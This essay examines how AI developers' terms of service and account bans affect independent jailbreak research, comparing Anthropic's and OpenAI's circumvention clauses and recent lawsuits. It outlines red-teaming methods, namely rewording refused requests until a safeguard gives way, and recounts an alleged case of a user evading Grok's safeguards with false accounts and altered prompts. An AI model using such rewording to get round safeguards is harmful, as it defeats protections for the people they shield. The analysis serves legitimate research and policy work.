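# Terms of service, account bans and their effect on independent jailbreak research

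## Why outsiders test AI safeguards, and what they agree to first

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own machines and sell access to them. To get an account, a user accepts the terms of service, a contract that commonly contains a circumvention clause, which forbids bypassing the product's safeguards. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI) as they stood in November 2025. All five had some rule against abusing the platform, often with a ban on breaching guardrails. The companies aim these clauses at people who want harmful output, but the clauses also apply to people who bypass safeguards to test them, and a developer can close either group's accounts.

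A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful output. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, if a model's safeguards make it refuse a request for nerve agent instructions, but an altered version of the request gets the instructions, the altered version is a jailbreak.

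People in the field often call this kind of testing red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group authorised to attack an organisation's systems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI researchers use the term more loosely, and that it now includes outsiders who test a released product with or without the company's consent.

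### What an outside test involves

The researchers list requests that the developer's usage policy forbids. This policy sets out the forbidden uses, and the terms of service make it binding. The researchers send each request many times in different forms, record the replies, and decide which contain forbidden material. They then write a paper that reports the share of those replies as a score.

A hypothetical university team chooses 200 forbidden requests and prepares 50 variants of each, making 10,000 prompts. It sends them all to one hosted model from an account in its own name, then publishes the success rates. Later sections return to this example because the contracts and enforcement systems are easier to follow with a specific study in mind.

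Suppose each of the 10,000 prompts had an independent 1% chance of getting through. About 100 replies would then contain forbidden material, a success rate of 1% per attempt. The chance that at least one of a request's 50 variants succeeds would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 40%, so about 79 of the 200 requests would succeed at least once. The real per-request rate could be a good deal lower, because variants aren't independent and successes tend to cluster where the safeguards are weaker. The per-request rate describes what a persistent user can get, and a test that sent each request only once could not estimate it.

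A clean score doesn't show why each attempt failed. Longpre and colleagues note that it is hard to tell from outside a closed product whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it, or the user interface cut the answer short.

### What outsiders add to a developer's own tests

Developers test their own safeguards, and some invite specialists to test them before release. The case for uninvited testing as well rests partly on trust. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies advertise their models' safety based on internal red teaming that no government or independent researcher can check, because the companies don't release evaluations that others could rerun. Invited testers only partly solve this problem, because the company picks them and those who want another invitation have a reason to be gentle.

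The other argument for outside testing is coverage. A hosted model may have users in many languages and trades, and even a good safety team is small by comparison. Longpre and colleagues list what outside researchers had found in released systems by early 2024: weaknesses in languages with little training text, a wide range of jailbreaks, flaws in image generators, and ways to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service. Longpre and colleagues do this work for a living and have an interest in being allowed to continue, but their list does show that outsiders find and publish real flaws. It is unclear how many of those flaws the developers already knew about, because companies seldom publish what their own teams find. Even when a company already knew of a flaw, publication is how customers, regulators and rival developers learn of it.

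Developers themselves increasingly rely on outside results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies use external evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to deploy, yet typically give the evaluators limited access, limited technical information and little time. The paper argues that wider access would reduce false negatives, meaning tests that miss a real danger, and would make the results more credible to others. It also acknowledges that outsiders with enough access could leak proprietary information, though it considers this unlikely, and that supporting them takes staff time. These arguments concern evaluators to whom the company has granted access, whereas the university team has only its account and so depends on what the ordinary customer contract allows.

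Researchers also need an account more than they did in earlier studies of online platforms. Anyone can read public posts on a social network or use a search engine. A chatbot's conversations with its users are private, so an outsider who wants to know how it behaves has to sign up and query it.

### The documents behind an account

Signing up binds the team to several documents at once. The main one is the terms of service, and the larger developers have more than one set. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists terms of use for individuals and a separate services agreement for businesses and developers. Anthropic divides its customers in a similar way, so one product can fall under either contract. A researcher who runs Claude Code, its programming tool, through a personal subscription is under the consumer terms, while a colleague who runs it through the API is under the commercial terms.

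The usage policy is a separate document that the contract incorporates by reference, so breaching the policy breaches the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the policy in this way, along with a list of supported countries and terms for particular services. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement likewise forbids customers to use the product in a way that violates the company's policies. A company can therefore keep one list of forbidden uses for everybody while varying the commercial conditions.

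Some features also have their own terms, including voice, beta versions and agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over the main agreement wherever the two conflict, so a team that has read only the main agreement may be relying on the wrong rule.

Some researchers also sign a program agreement, a contract for a particular project or access scheme in which a developer can permit what its usage policy otherwise forbids. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what such an agreement might contain for evaluators who work closely with a developer: the access they get, how they handle sensitive information, what protects their independence, and which activities carry no legal risk if the evaluators keep to the agreed methods and scope. The paper acknowledges that negotiating these terms makes agreements slower and more expensive for both sides. The university team in the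 example has no such agreement and works under the ordinary terms.

The right documents can be hard to find. Davidson and colleagues had little trouble with Anthropic's but struggled with Google's. Google has terms for the Gemini programming interface, general terms for its interfaces, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, and they think it is hard for any user to know which of these apply. They also observe that terms typically become stricter over time. Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to put most updates into effect 30 days after posting them, though not retroactively. A team that collects data over three months could start under one version and finish under another, and a second team that tries to repeat the study a year later may not be able to do so under the same terms.

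### App, programming interface, reseller, download

How the team reaches the model decides which contract it signs and, to some extent, what it is testing.

Most of the public uses the consumer app, but it is poorly suited to sending 10,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit access by bot or script unless the user has an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid users to extract output automatically. A script that pasted the prompts into the app would therefore break a rule regardless of their content. Typing them by hand at one a minute would take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

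Large tests usually use an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer, often an organisation, is responsible for all activity on its account and must cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the service. If a university shares one account, a jailbreak study can therefore affect everyone who uses it.

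*Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes a drawback of using the API to study chatbots that give health advice. The app may remember earlier conversations, route a question differently, or have safety layers that the API lacks, so a study through the API may miss behaviour that ordinary users meet. Even the researchers who most want to know how the public product behaves are pushed towards the API. The effect on a jailbreak score will depend on the product, and researchers could measure it only by testing both the app and the API.

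Customers who buy access to a model through a cloud reseller pay a different company but may still have to follow the developer's rules. When Anthropic (2024) offered Claude through Google's Vertex service, its terms required customers to follow its acceptable use policy and make reasonable efforts to hold their own users to it. Anthropic received data on the volume of use, but not the content of the prompts. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* explicitly covers people who use the apps, developers on the API, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude.

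Anybody can download and run an open-weight model's parameters. A license still applies, but a team testing the model needs no account with the developer, so there is none to suspend. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason Meta's Llama models were popular among red teamers at the time. However, the team tests only the model itself, because the filters and account monitoring around a hosted product don't come with the download.

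### A rule against bypassing, and work that consists of bypassing

A developer has good reasons for a flat prohibition. It has to be able to remove people who want the harmful output, preferably before they get it, and it can judge them only by an account name and a series of prompts. If it exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, people could avoid a ban by lying. Well-intentioned tests also carry risks, because each success produces the forbidden material and other people can use a published method.

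Researchers test safeguards by trying to get around them, which is the act the terms forbid. Even if the usage policy allowed the university team to send its 200 requests in plain form and count refusals, the count would be weak evidence of what a determined user can extract. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms they examined would prohibit published work on breaching guardrails, work they regard as critically important.

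Good faith separates the two kinds of user. Longpre and colleagues start from the definition of good-faith security research that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2022. It covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm, and using what one learns primarily to promote security or safety. They extend it from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy disallows. The definition describes the university team well, but it is awkward for a company to apply to an account, because purpose and later use don't appear in a server log. Ten thousand prompts from the team may look much like ten thousand from someone seeking a weapon recipe until the team publishes.

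One proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to suspend or sue people who follow stated research rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into a legal part, which covers lawsuits, and a technical part, which covers accounts, because a researcher can lose access without being sued. Protection would depend on the researcher's conduct, judged afterwards if there were a dispute. They admit that telling researchers from abusers is the difficult part, and suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet people in advance or hear appeals. As a precedent, they cite Meta's sharing of social media data through the University of Michigan. This is a fair precedent for the vetting, though reading data is a smaller privilege than extracting forbidden output. In March 2024 the proposal's backers published an open letter on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at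 Columbia University, asking AI companies for both protections. More than 350 people signed it.

The signatories were worried about a chilling effect, in which people don't do or don't publish lawful, useful work because they fear the consequences. The university team might never start its study. Less visibly, it might replace its 200 requests with milder ones, or finish the work and show the results only to a few colleagues.

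## The clauses that forbid bypassing safeguards

Developers that forbid jailbreaking can differ in what they prohibit. One clause may apply only once somebody gets past a safeguard, while another applies as soon as somebody starts testing. The wording also determines whether a researcher's motive counts and whether the company can give permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have each rewritten their rules several times since 2023, and small changes in wording matter to anyone planning a test.

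### How Anthropic's clause grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, effective 15 September 2023, had no clause on jailbreaking, but it forbade users to interfere with Anthropic's products or to violate the security or integrity of any software application. Anthropic could have interpreted either rule broadly enough to cover a jailbreak, but a researcher could not have told from the policy whether it would.

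By 6 June 2024, Anthropic's policy explicitly banned users from intentionally bypassing a product's capabilities or restrictions to make the model produce harmful outputs, unless Anthropic had approved their use case. The policy gave jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of its user's instructions.

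Anthropic announced the current wording in a revision on 8 October 2026, effective from 12 November, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a note by the law firm Marks & Clerk. The revised terms bar users from intentionally bypassing or interfering with capabilities, restrictions or guardrails "without prior authorization". The examples now include instructing the model to produce harmful outputs and getting round the sign-up or log-in process.

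The 2026 text is broader than the 2024 text. For example, a researcher who studies filter mistakes might reword a harmless question about household bleach until it gets past a filter that wrongly blocked it. Seeking harmful output was part of the 2024 definition of a breach, so she could have answered that she never sought any. Under the 2026 text she has intentionally bypassed a guardrail, whatever her purpose. Anthropic may not want to pursue her, but the clause, read literally, covers her work. The change matters less to the university team, because all 200 of its requests are for forbidden material and would breach either version.

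The clause applies only to people who "intentionally" bypass a safeguard, so it does not cover someone who does so by accident, for example by pasting in a document that happens to contain a prompt injection. It makes no exception for good motives, so it still applies to a research team that bypasses a safeguard on purpose.

Under the 2026 wording, the team can run the study only if Anthropic approves it first, but Anthropic doesn't say in the clause whom to ask. Elsewhere in the policy, it mentions programs in which users can apply for adjusted safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, but it doesn't connect those programs to the jailbreak clause.

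### Research exceptions and where they stop

Anthropic's policy contains an exception for security research that readers could easily mistake for the permission the team needs. It appears in the section on compromising computer systems, which forbids using Claude to find or exploit vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorization, write malware, or bypass authentication, among other things. The exception covers research on systems the user owns or operates, research the system's owner has authorized, and research within the scope of an authorized bug bounty (a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) or vulnerability disclosure policy. All of it must comply with the law.

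The exception opens with the words "This section does not prohibit", and the jailbreak clause is in a different section, on abuse of Anthropic's own platform. The exception lets a security researcher use Claude to probe her university's servers with the university's consent, but it does not clearly let her probe Claude itself.

A researcher would still need permission if a jailbreak were treated as a vulnerability like any other. That description may well be right, since Claude runs on computers too, but Anthropic owns the system, so she would need its authorization or a bounty scheme whose scope includes jailbreaks. The jailbreak clause already requires the same permission.

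Anthropic writes its other exceptions the same way. The surveillance section allows authorized security research and journalism, provided they don't serve the purposes it forbids. The rule against impersonating people has an exception for clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. The platform section has no research exception, and it is hard to infer a general one because the policy attaches exceptions to particular rules elsewhere.

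Press coverage of the October announcement may have added to the confusion. Most of it concerned a new rule against "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) said researchers could continue testing model behaviour, and Marks & Clerk listed model testing and research as things the company does not prohibit. Both were describing the limits of the cruelty rule. That allowance probably covers someone who insults Claude for an afternoon to see how it responds, but jailbreaking still falls under the platform section and requires prior authorization.

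Unlike the jailbreak clause, the cruelty rule takes purpose into account. It prohibits only needless cruelty, by which Anthropic means repeated abuse with no discernible purpose, according to Marks & Clerk. Anthropic could have written the jailbreak clause similarly, forbidding people to bypass safeguards without a legitimate research purpose. People could lie about their purpose, but leaving it out was still a choice, because the same policy considers it elsewhere.

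Anthropic also forbids people to use Claude for actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Researchers do use one model to write attacks on another, and the wording covers this. The rule has neither the word "intentionally" nor an exception for authorized work. Jailbreak research was probably not the main target, since the rule is in a section on fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, listed with phishing, fake documents and pyramid schemes.

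### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

Anthropic has also changed the point at which it may act against an account. In 2023 it reserved the right to respond if it discovered that someone's usage violated its policies. The June 2024 policy used the phrase "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a revision that took effect on 15 September 2025. The revision evidently kept that trigger, because Anthropic (2026) used nearly the same words on a transparency page last updated in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, still has "learn" in a copy captured on 6 March 2026.

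Under the November 2026 policy, Anthropic may now act "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy". This lowers the threshold, because the company needs only a suspicion, and only of a possible violation. ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of the revision lists the new option of a warning, but not the change from learning of a violation to suspecting one.

It is hard to tell how much this changes in practice. Monitoring software produces suspicions more often than proof, so the new text may describe what Anthropic was already doing. In 2024 Anthropic could throttle (slow down), suspend or terminate access, and it can now also warn the user or limit access. A warning on suspicion seems reasonable, but the same suspicion is enough for termination, and the policy doesn't tie heavier penalties to stronger evidence.

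Anthropic notes in its new policy that running into a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation, which helps the researcher. But the policy does not cover what Anthropic may infer from thousands of blocks in a row, which the university team would run into because about 99% of its prompts fail.

### OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing

OpenAI once checked uses in advance. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped requiring developers to wait for approval of their applications, and the next month it stopped requiring them to register their applications. OpenAI would instead monitor for violations automatically and manually. This made it much easier to build on the company's models, but OpenAI would normally find out about a use after it had begun.

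OpenAI's *Usage policies* (February 2023) mentioned research only briefly, making the use of model outputs in research, livestreams and demonstrations subject to a separate Sharing & Publication Policy. This condition did not exempt research from the other rules. OpenAI's current consumer terms still require users to comply with the Sharing & Publication Policy.

In October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of policies for all its products. *Usage policies* (2025) warned that anyone who broke or circumvented the company's rules and safeguards might lose access or face other penalties. The version effective 20 November 2026 repeats the warning and bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", both of which bear directly on jailbreak research. The changelog for that revision mentions model training, young people, high-stakes uses and national security but not safety testing,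 so the ban on testing probably predates it.

Both bans come under the heading "Protect people", in a list that also includes terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI explains neither. "Unsolicited" presumably means that OpenAI didn't ask for the test, but the policy leaves unclear whether a public invitation to report flaws would count as asking. It also doesn't define safety testing. If a hospital checks how ChatGPT answers questions about overdoses before letting staff use it, that is safety testing in any ordinary sense, and OpenAI presumably didn't ask for it.

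The November 2026 list has no standing exception for red teaming or academic work. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" case-by-case exceptions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. The policy's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A university could ask for an exception, but the policy gives little indication of how likely OpenAI would be to grant it.

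In its rules on training rival models, OpenAI allows people to use its models for "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking", but only "within these boundaries". A jailbreak study is a kind of model evaluation, but OpenAI most likely wanted to reassure people that evaluating its models doesn't count as using them to train a competitor. The team would be rash to treat the sentence as a licence for safety tests that the same document forbids by name.

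People who use ChatGPT through a personal account are also bound by OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where separate terms apply. The *Terms of Use* forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A researcher would have a weak argument that a harmless bypass is allowed. Bypassing is listed as an example of illegal, harmful or abusive activity, but each example is itself something users "may not" do.

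OpenAI may suspend or terminate a personal account if it determines that the user breached the terms or the usage policies. "Determine" is a higher bar than Anthropic's "suspect" because it suggests that somebody has reached a conclusion. OpenAI can also act if it determines that someone's use could cause risk or harm to anyone, which narrows the difference. Users who think OpenAI made a mistake can appeal.

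The table sets the main versions side by side.

| Document and effective date | Forbidden act | Whether intent matters | Permission or research exception | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy, 15 September 2023 | Interfering with products; jailbreaking not mentioned | Not mentioned | None for research | Warning, changed safety settings, suspension |
| Anthropic, usage policy, 6 June 2024 | Bypassing restrictions to obtain harmful outputs | Must be deliberate and aim at harmful output; good motive no defence | Use case approved by Anthropic | Throttling, suspension, termination |
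| Anthropic, usage policy, 12 November 2026 | Bypassing or interfering with capabilities, restrictions or guardrails | Must be deliberate; good motive no defence | Prior authorization; security exception covers another section | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination |
| OpenAI, consumer terms, 1 January 2026 | Bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations | Not mentioned | None in the clause | Suspension, termination, deletion of the account |
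| OpenAI, usage policy, 20 November 2026 | Unsolicited safety testing; circumventing safeguards | Not mentioned | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners | Loss of access, other penalties |

### The Bath comparison of five providers

Davidson and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of Bath, made the broadest comparison of these documents. The terms they collected in November 2025 were unchanged when they submitted the paper in January 2026. They started with Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and copied each clause into a table. Then they checked the other four companies' terms against it and added any clauses that Anthropic's lacked. They published the full table and a summary in 15 categories.

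In that summary, Anthropic's terms cover all 15 categories, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Platform abuse, which includes circumvention clauses, is one of only four categories that all five companies cover, along with illegal activity, violence or hate, and child safety.

Davidson and colleagues took their categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which partly explains why those two companies score highest. A mark in the table shows only that a company has some rule on the subject. Google covers ten categories but has few specific clauses in each, and DeepSeek has a loosely organised list of general bans. The coding isn't entirely consistent, since they report some language on fraud or deception in all five sets of terms but leave DeepSeek's entry for fraud blank in the summary table.

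Vague terms give jailbreak researchers more room to argue that a test is allowed, but they give the company just as much room to decide that it isn't. Davidson and colleagues describe researchers having to guess what a company meant and hope that their reading matches. How to get permission can be just as unclear. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed national security and intelligence uses only with its review and approval, but the researchers noted that the terms didn't link to a direct way to request it.

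They propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms, which would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on existing academic licences for proprietary software and datasets. This is attractive for jailbreak studies because a university ethics committee could vouch that account holders are researchers. It would work less well for independent researchers who have no committee, and a committee used to protecting volunteers may not be a good judge of how to store working instructions for making a weapon.

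Davidson and colleagues compared documents and did not interview researchers. They acknowledge that interviews with affected researchers would help validate their inferences about research. Their conclusion that the terms prohibit work on breaching guardrails is therefore an interpretation of the contracts. It can't show how many researchers know about the clauses or have changed a study because of them.

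### Where the university team breaches

Suppose the team first sends its 200 requests in plain form, as a baseline, to see how many the model refuses. The team then sends the 10,000 variants. When it breaches its contract depends on which clause applies.

The team breaches OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing with its first baseline prompt. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the test, and the ban applies whether or not the team bypasses a safeguard, so the team would breach it even if the model refused all 200 requests. The team's good purpose counts against it, because someone who sent the same prompt to get the weapon recipe would breach OpenAI's rule on weapons but not its ban on testing.

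Anthropic's jailbreak clause probably doesn't cover most of the baseline, because a plain request that Claude refuses hasn't bypassed a guardrail. Other parts of the policy could still apply. Most of its content rules forbid using Claude to do something harmful, such as developing a weapon, and a team that counts refusals isn't doing that. The rule on sexually explicit content is stricter. It forbids users to "depict or request" sex acts, so any of the 200 requests that ask for such content would break the rule even if Claude refuses.

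The variants breach the jailbreak clause, though it isn't obvious which ones do. Only the 100 or so prompts that got through count if "bypass" requires success, but nearly all 10,000 count if an attempt is enough. The clause also covers interfering with guardrails and gives instructing the model to produce harmful outputs as an example, which favours the wider reading. Even the narrower reading gives the team little protection in practice, since Anthropic may act on suspicion. Spreading the prompts over several new accounts would make matters worse, because Anthropic separately forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection or circumvent guardrails.

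If the team tests an OpenAI model and uses Claude only to write the variants, it can still breach Anthropic's rule on other platforms. That rule covers other companies' terms as well as their guardrails, so the team may breach it as soon as it uses Claude's variants in a test that OpenAI hasn't invited, and at the latest when one gets past the model's guardrails. The team then risks losing both its OpenAI and Anthropic accounts.

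With OpenAI's permission, the team would no longer be circumventing OpenAI's terms, but it would still be circumventing OpenAI's guardrails, and Anthropic's rule has no exception for tests that the other company has approved. Anthropic would probably not object to an authorized test. The team could ask Anthropic to confirm that, or avoid the clause by writing the variants by hand or with an open-weight model.

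## What a breach of the terms can cost

If a developer decides that the university team has broken its terms, the team will most likely lose some or all of its access. The developer can cut off access by itself in minutes, whereas a lawsuit can take years and lets a judge examine the contract. Suspensions also seem to be much more common than lawsuits. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reports that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told a court in July 2026 that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year. The company gave this figure in a complaint against a single user, which Brittain describes as one of the first cases of its kind.

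### What the developer can do without a court

A warning is the mildest response. It has no direct consequences for the team, but a team that carries on after one can no longer claim to have misread the policy. Throttling harms a large study more than it harms most customers. At ten prompts an hour, the 10,000 prompts would take about six weeks of continuous running. Other limits can spoil the results. If the developer tightens the safeguards on the account halfway through, the model becomes harder to jailbreak for the remaining prompts, and the team may not know that anything has changed.

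A suspension stops data collection. If the team works through its requests in order and is suspended after 6,000 prompts, it has complete results for 120 requests and none for the other 80. The success rate may then be misleading, particularly if the team sorted its list by topic.

The team may also lose money and data. Customers often pay for API use in advance, and the contract determines whether a banned customer gets the unspent balance back. Chat histories, uploaded files and customised models are stored on the developer's machines, so they may disappear with the account, though the team keeps any replies it has saved on its own machines.

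The developer can then refuse to restore the researchers' access. Even after the study ends, they can't test the developer's next model or rerun the experiment when a reviewer asks. Opening an account under another name would be a further breach, at least under Anthropic's ban on using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

A banned user can appeal to the company, but a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. In October 2026 a US appeals court ruled against a Canadian news site that accused Meta of breaching their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded Meta because it was acting as a publisher. The law protects companies that host or pass on other people's content. An AI developer's own model writes the replies, so a court might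 not give the developer the same protection. The developer would still have other defences, such as its contractual right to suspend accounts.

### What the developer would have to prove in court

To win a contract claim against the team, a developer would have to show that the team agreed to the terms and broke one of them, and that the breach caused a loss.

It is usually easy to show that someone with an account agreed to the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), US courts generally enforce clickwrap, terms that the user had to click to accept. They don't enforce browsewrap, terms that are only posted somewhere on the site. A sign-in wrap, a notice near the button saying that using the service means accepting the terms, falls in between. ChatGPT used a sign-in wrap when Henderson and Lemley checked, while Anthropic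 made people accept its terms to create a Claude account.

Companies sometimes fail to show that their terms bind users. In 2026 xAI relied on its terms to try to move a privacy suit over Grok to Texas, but PPC Land reported that the court found the notice too faint to bind the users. KQED reported that users' lawyers also objected that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. This defence would be weaker for the university team if it had clicked to accept the terms of an API account in its own name. The parties might still dispute who was bound, for example if a doctoral student clicked "accept" without authority to commit the university. A colleague who only analysed the saved replies would have agreed to nothing, and Henderson and Lemley point out that terms bind only the people who deal with the company.

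The developer would have little trouble proving a breach, because its logs would contain the prompts and the team's paper would describe the method and report the success rate.

The developer would struggle to show that the breach caused it much loss. Contract damages normally compensate the other side for its losses and aren't meant to punish. The team paid for its 10,000 prompts, and if it stored the hundred or so harmful replies securely, nobody else saw them. The developer could claim for the hours its staff spent investigating the account, perhaps a few thousand dollars. It could also try to claim the cost of repairing the flaw, but the flaw was there before the team found it, and the repair leaves the developer with a better product. A court might award a token sum for the breach alone, but that would be far less than the cost of suing.

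Lost business could cost the developer much more, for example if a bank reads the paper and cancels its contract. But the bank is leaving because of a true finding, and it would presumably also leave if an invited tester had published the same result. It is therefore hard to say that the forbidden prompts caused the loss.

The developer could also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the breach. US courts normally require harm that money can't repair, and a company that can simply close the account has less need for an order. An injunction would be more useful against someone who keeps returning under false names.

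### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

An appeals court is considering whether a company can recover advertising revenue it lost because of a critic's research. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, used a data-scraping tool to collect posts from X, formerly Twitter, and published reports on the hate speech it found. X sued in July 2023. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X claims that CCDH breached terms prohibiting scraping and that the research cost X millions of dollars because advertisers left in response. X had a clear rule and a large loss to point to, which is more than most developers would have against a jailbreak researcher.

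The trial judge dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* on 25 March 2024 (Breyer, 2024). His opinion began by contrasting X's complaint with those whose true purpose a reader can only guess at. Courthouse News reported that he found the First Amendment protected the nonprofit's activity. The Knight Institute and other civil liberties groups had urged him to dismiss the case, arguing that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or to collect damages for purely reputational harm.

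After the ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of those allies, said X had recast a hopeless defamation claim as a breach of contract. A company suing for defamation has to show that the critic said something false. If it could recover the same losses by suing for breach of contract, it could win damages over a true report.

The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on 30 September 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, reported that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. By early November the court had not ruled.

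A win for CCDH would only partly help jailbreak researchers. CCDH collected public posts, and the Knight Institute stresses in its briefs how much researchers depend on public data. The university team works inside a private account and gets a model to produce forbidden material, so a judge may have less sympathy for its conduct. The reasoning about damages carries over better, because in both cases the company loses money when customers read the findings and leave. A Ninth Circuit precedent would carry the most weight in federal courts in the western states, including California, but it wouldn't bind courts in Texas, where xAI's terms send disputes.

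### Henderson and Lemley's doubts about enforcement

Henderson and Lemley think the problem goes well beyond proving loss, and that most restrictions in AI terms are of questionable legal force. They think developers probably have no copyright in a model's outputs, and perhaps none in its parameters, so it is unclear what a company is licensing when it attaches conditions to them. Without copyright, a developer has to rely on contract law, which in the US is mostly state law. Under a doctrine called preemption, some courts won't let a company use a state contract claim to create a copyright-like right that federal copyright law doesn't give it. Henderson and Lemley see courts becoming more willing to apply this doctrine. They expect clauses against competitors to be the hardest to enforce, because antitrust law and public policy also count against them. They don't expect the Computer Fraud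 and Abuse Act, a US computer-crime law, to help developers much either.

The preemption argument works best against rules on copying outputs. A circumvention clause governs how a customer behaves while using a service and restricts very little copying. Henderson and Lemley accept that a company can generally refuse access to anyone, and that courts may enforce some narrow terms on responsible use. The university team would therefore be unwise to rely on preemption, and would have a better defence in arguing that the breach caused no loss.

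They also object on policy grounds that many of these clauses chill good-faith research and restrict competition. They would prefer that legislatures, rather than companies, separate good uses of AI from bad ones, but they admit that this leaves developers with fewer tools against real misuse.

Henderson and Lemley's best-known claim is that, when they wrote, no model creator had tried to enforce its terms through damages or an injunction, though some had suspended accounts. For example, the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion contained prohibitions that would cover making sexual images of real people without their consent, yet no private suits followed against the many people who made them. Henderson and Lemley thought this was probably because such claims were legally doubtful. They rejected cost as an explanation because the developers include some of the world's largest companies.

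The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of what a court would decide, because companies may have other reasons not to sue. Suspending an account is quicker, most users couldn't pay a large judgment, and a company that sued a researcher would look as if it had something to hide.

### xAI sues its users

xAI countersued Ashley St. Clair in January 2026, so the claim that no developer had sued is out of date. St. Clair had sued the company over sexualised images that Grok made of her. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that xAI accused her of breaching its user agreement by suing outside Texas, and sought an undisclosed sum of money. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that the terms didn't apply, since her complaint was about images made without her consent and not about her own use of the platform. In April she asked the Texas court to throw the case out as "jurisdictional bullying", according to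 Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*.

xAI's July 2026 suit against Terry Harwood is much closer to jailbreaking. xAI alleges that Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. According to the complaint, quoted in The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get round the safeguards. When Grok refused, he allegedly altered the prompts and tried again. xAI wants damages and a permanent order keeping him off Grok. As far as The Next Web knows, no AI company had previously sued a user over its own model's output. Harwood had not publicly responded when it reported the suit.

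Rewording a refused prompt until it works is also the team's method. If a court held that such rewording was itself a breach, another developer could cite the decision against a university researcher, even though the researcher has little in common with a man accused of exploiting children. The court may never rule on that question, because xAI could win by default if Harwood doesn't defend himself. A default judgment would be weak evidence of how a court would treat a contested claim.

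The suit also relies on an indemnity clause, which makes a customer cover the company's costs when other people bring claims over the customer's conduct. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that xAI is using the clause to try to make Harwood pay for the lawsuits his victims have brought against it. This avoids the difficulty of proving lost sales, because the company's loss is whatever the victims' claims cost it.

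An indemnity clause matters little to the university team unless an outsider has a claim. If some of the 200 requests asked for sexual images of real people, those people might sue the developer. A stranger might also use the published jailbreak to hurt somebody, and the victim might sue. The developer could then ask the team to pay if the clause covered claims connected with the team's use. The team would reply that the stranger caused the harm, and its position would be stronger if it had left the working prompts out of the paper.

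The contract may also determine who hears the dispute. Many US consumer contracts have an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and leaves little room for appeal. Arbitration may suit a researcher who only wants unspent credits back, since it can be cheaper than court. But arbitrators seldom publish their decisions, so one researcher's win probably won't help others with similar disputes.

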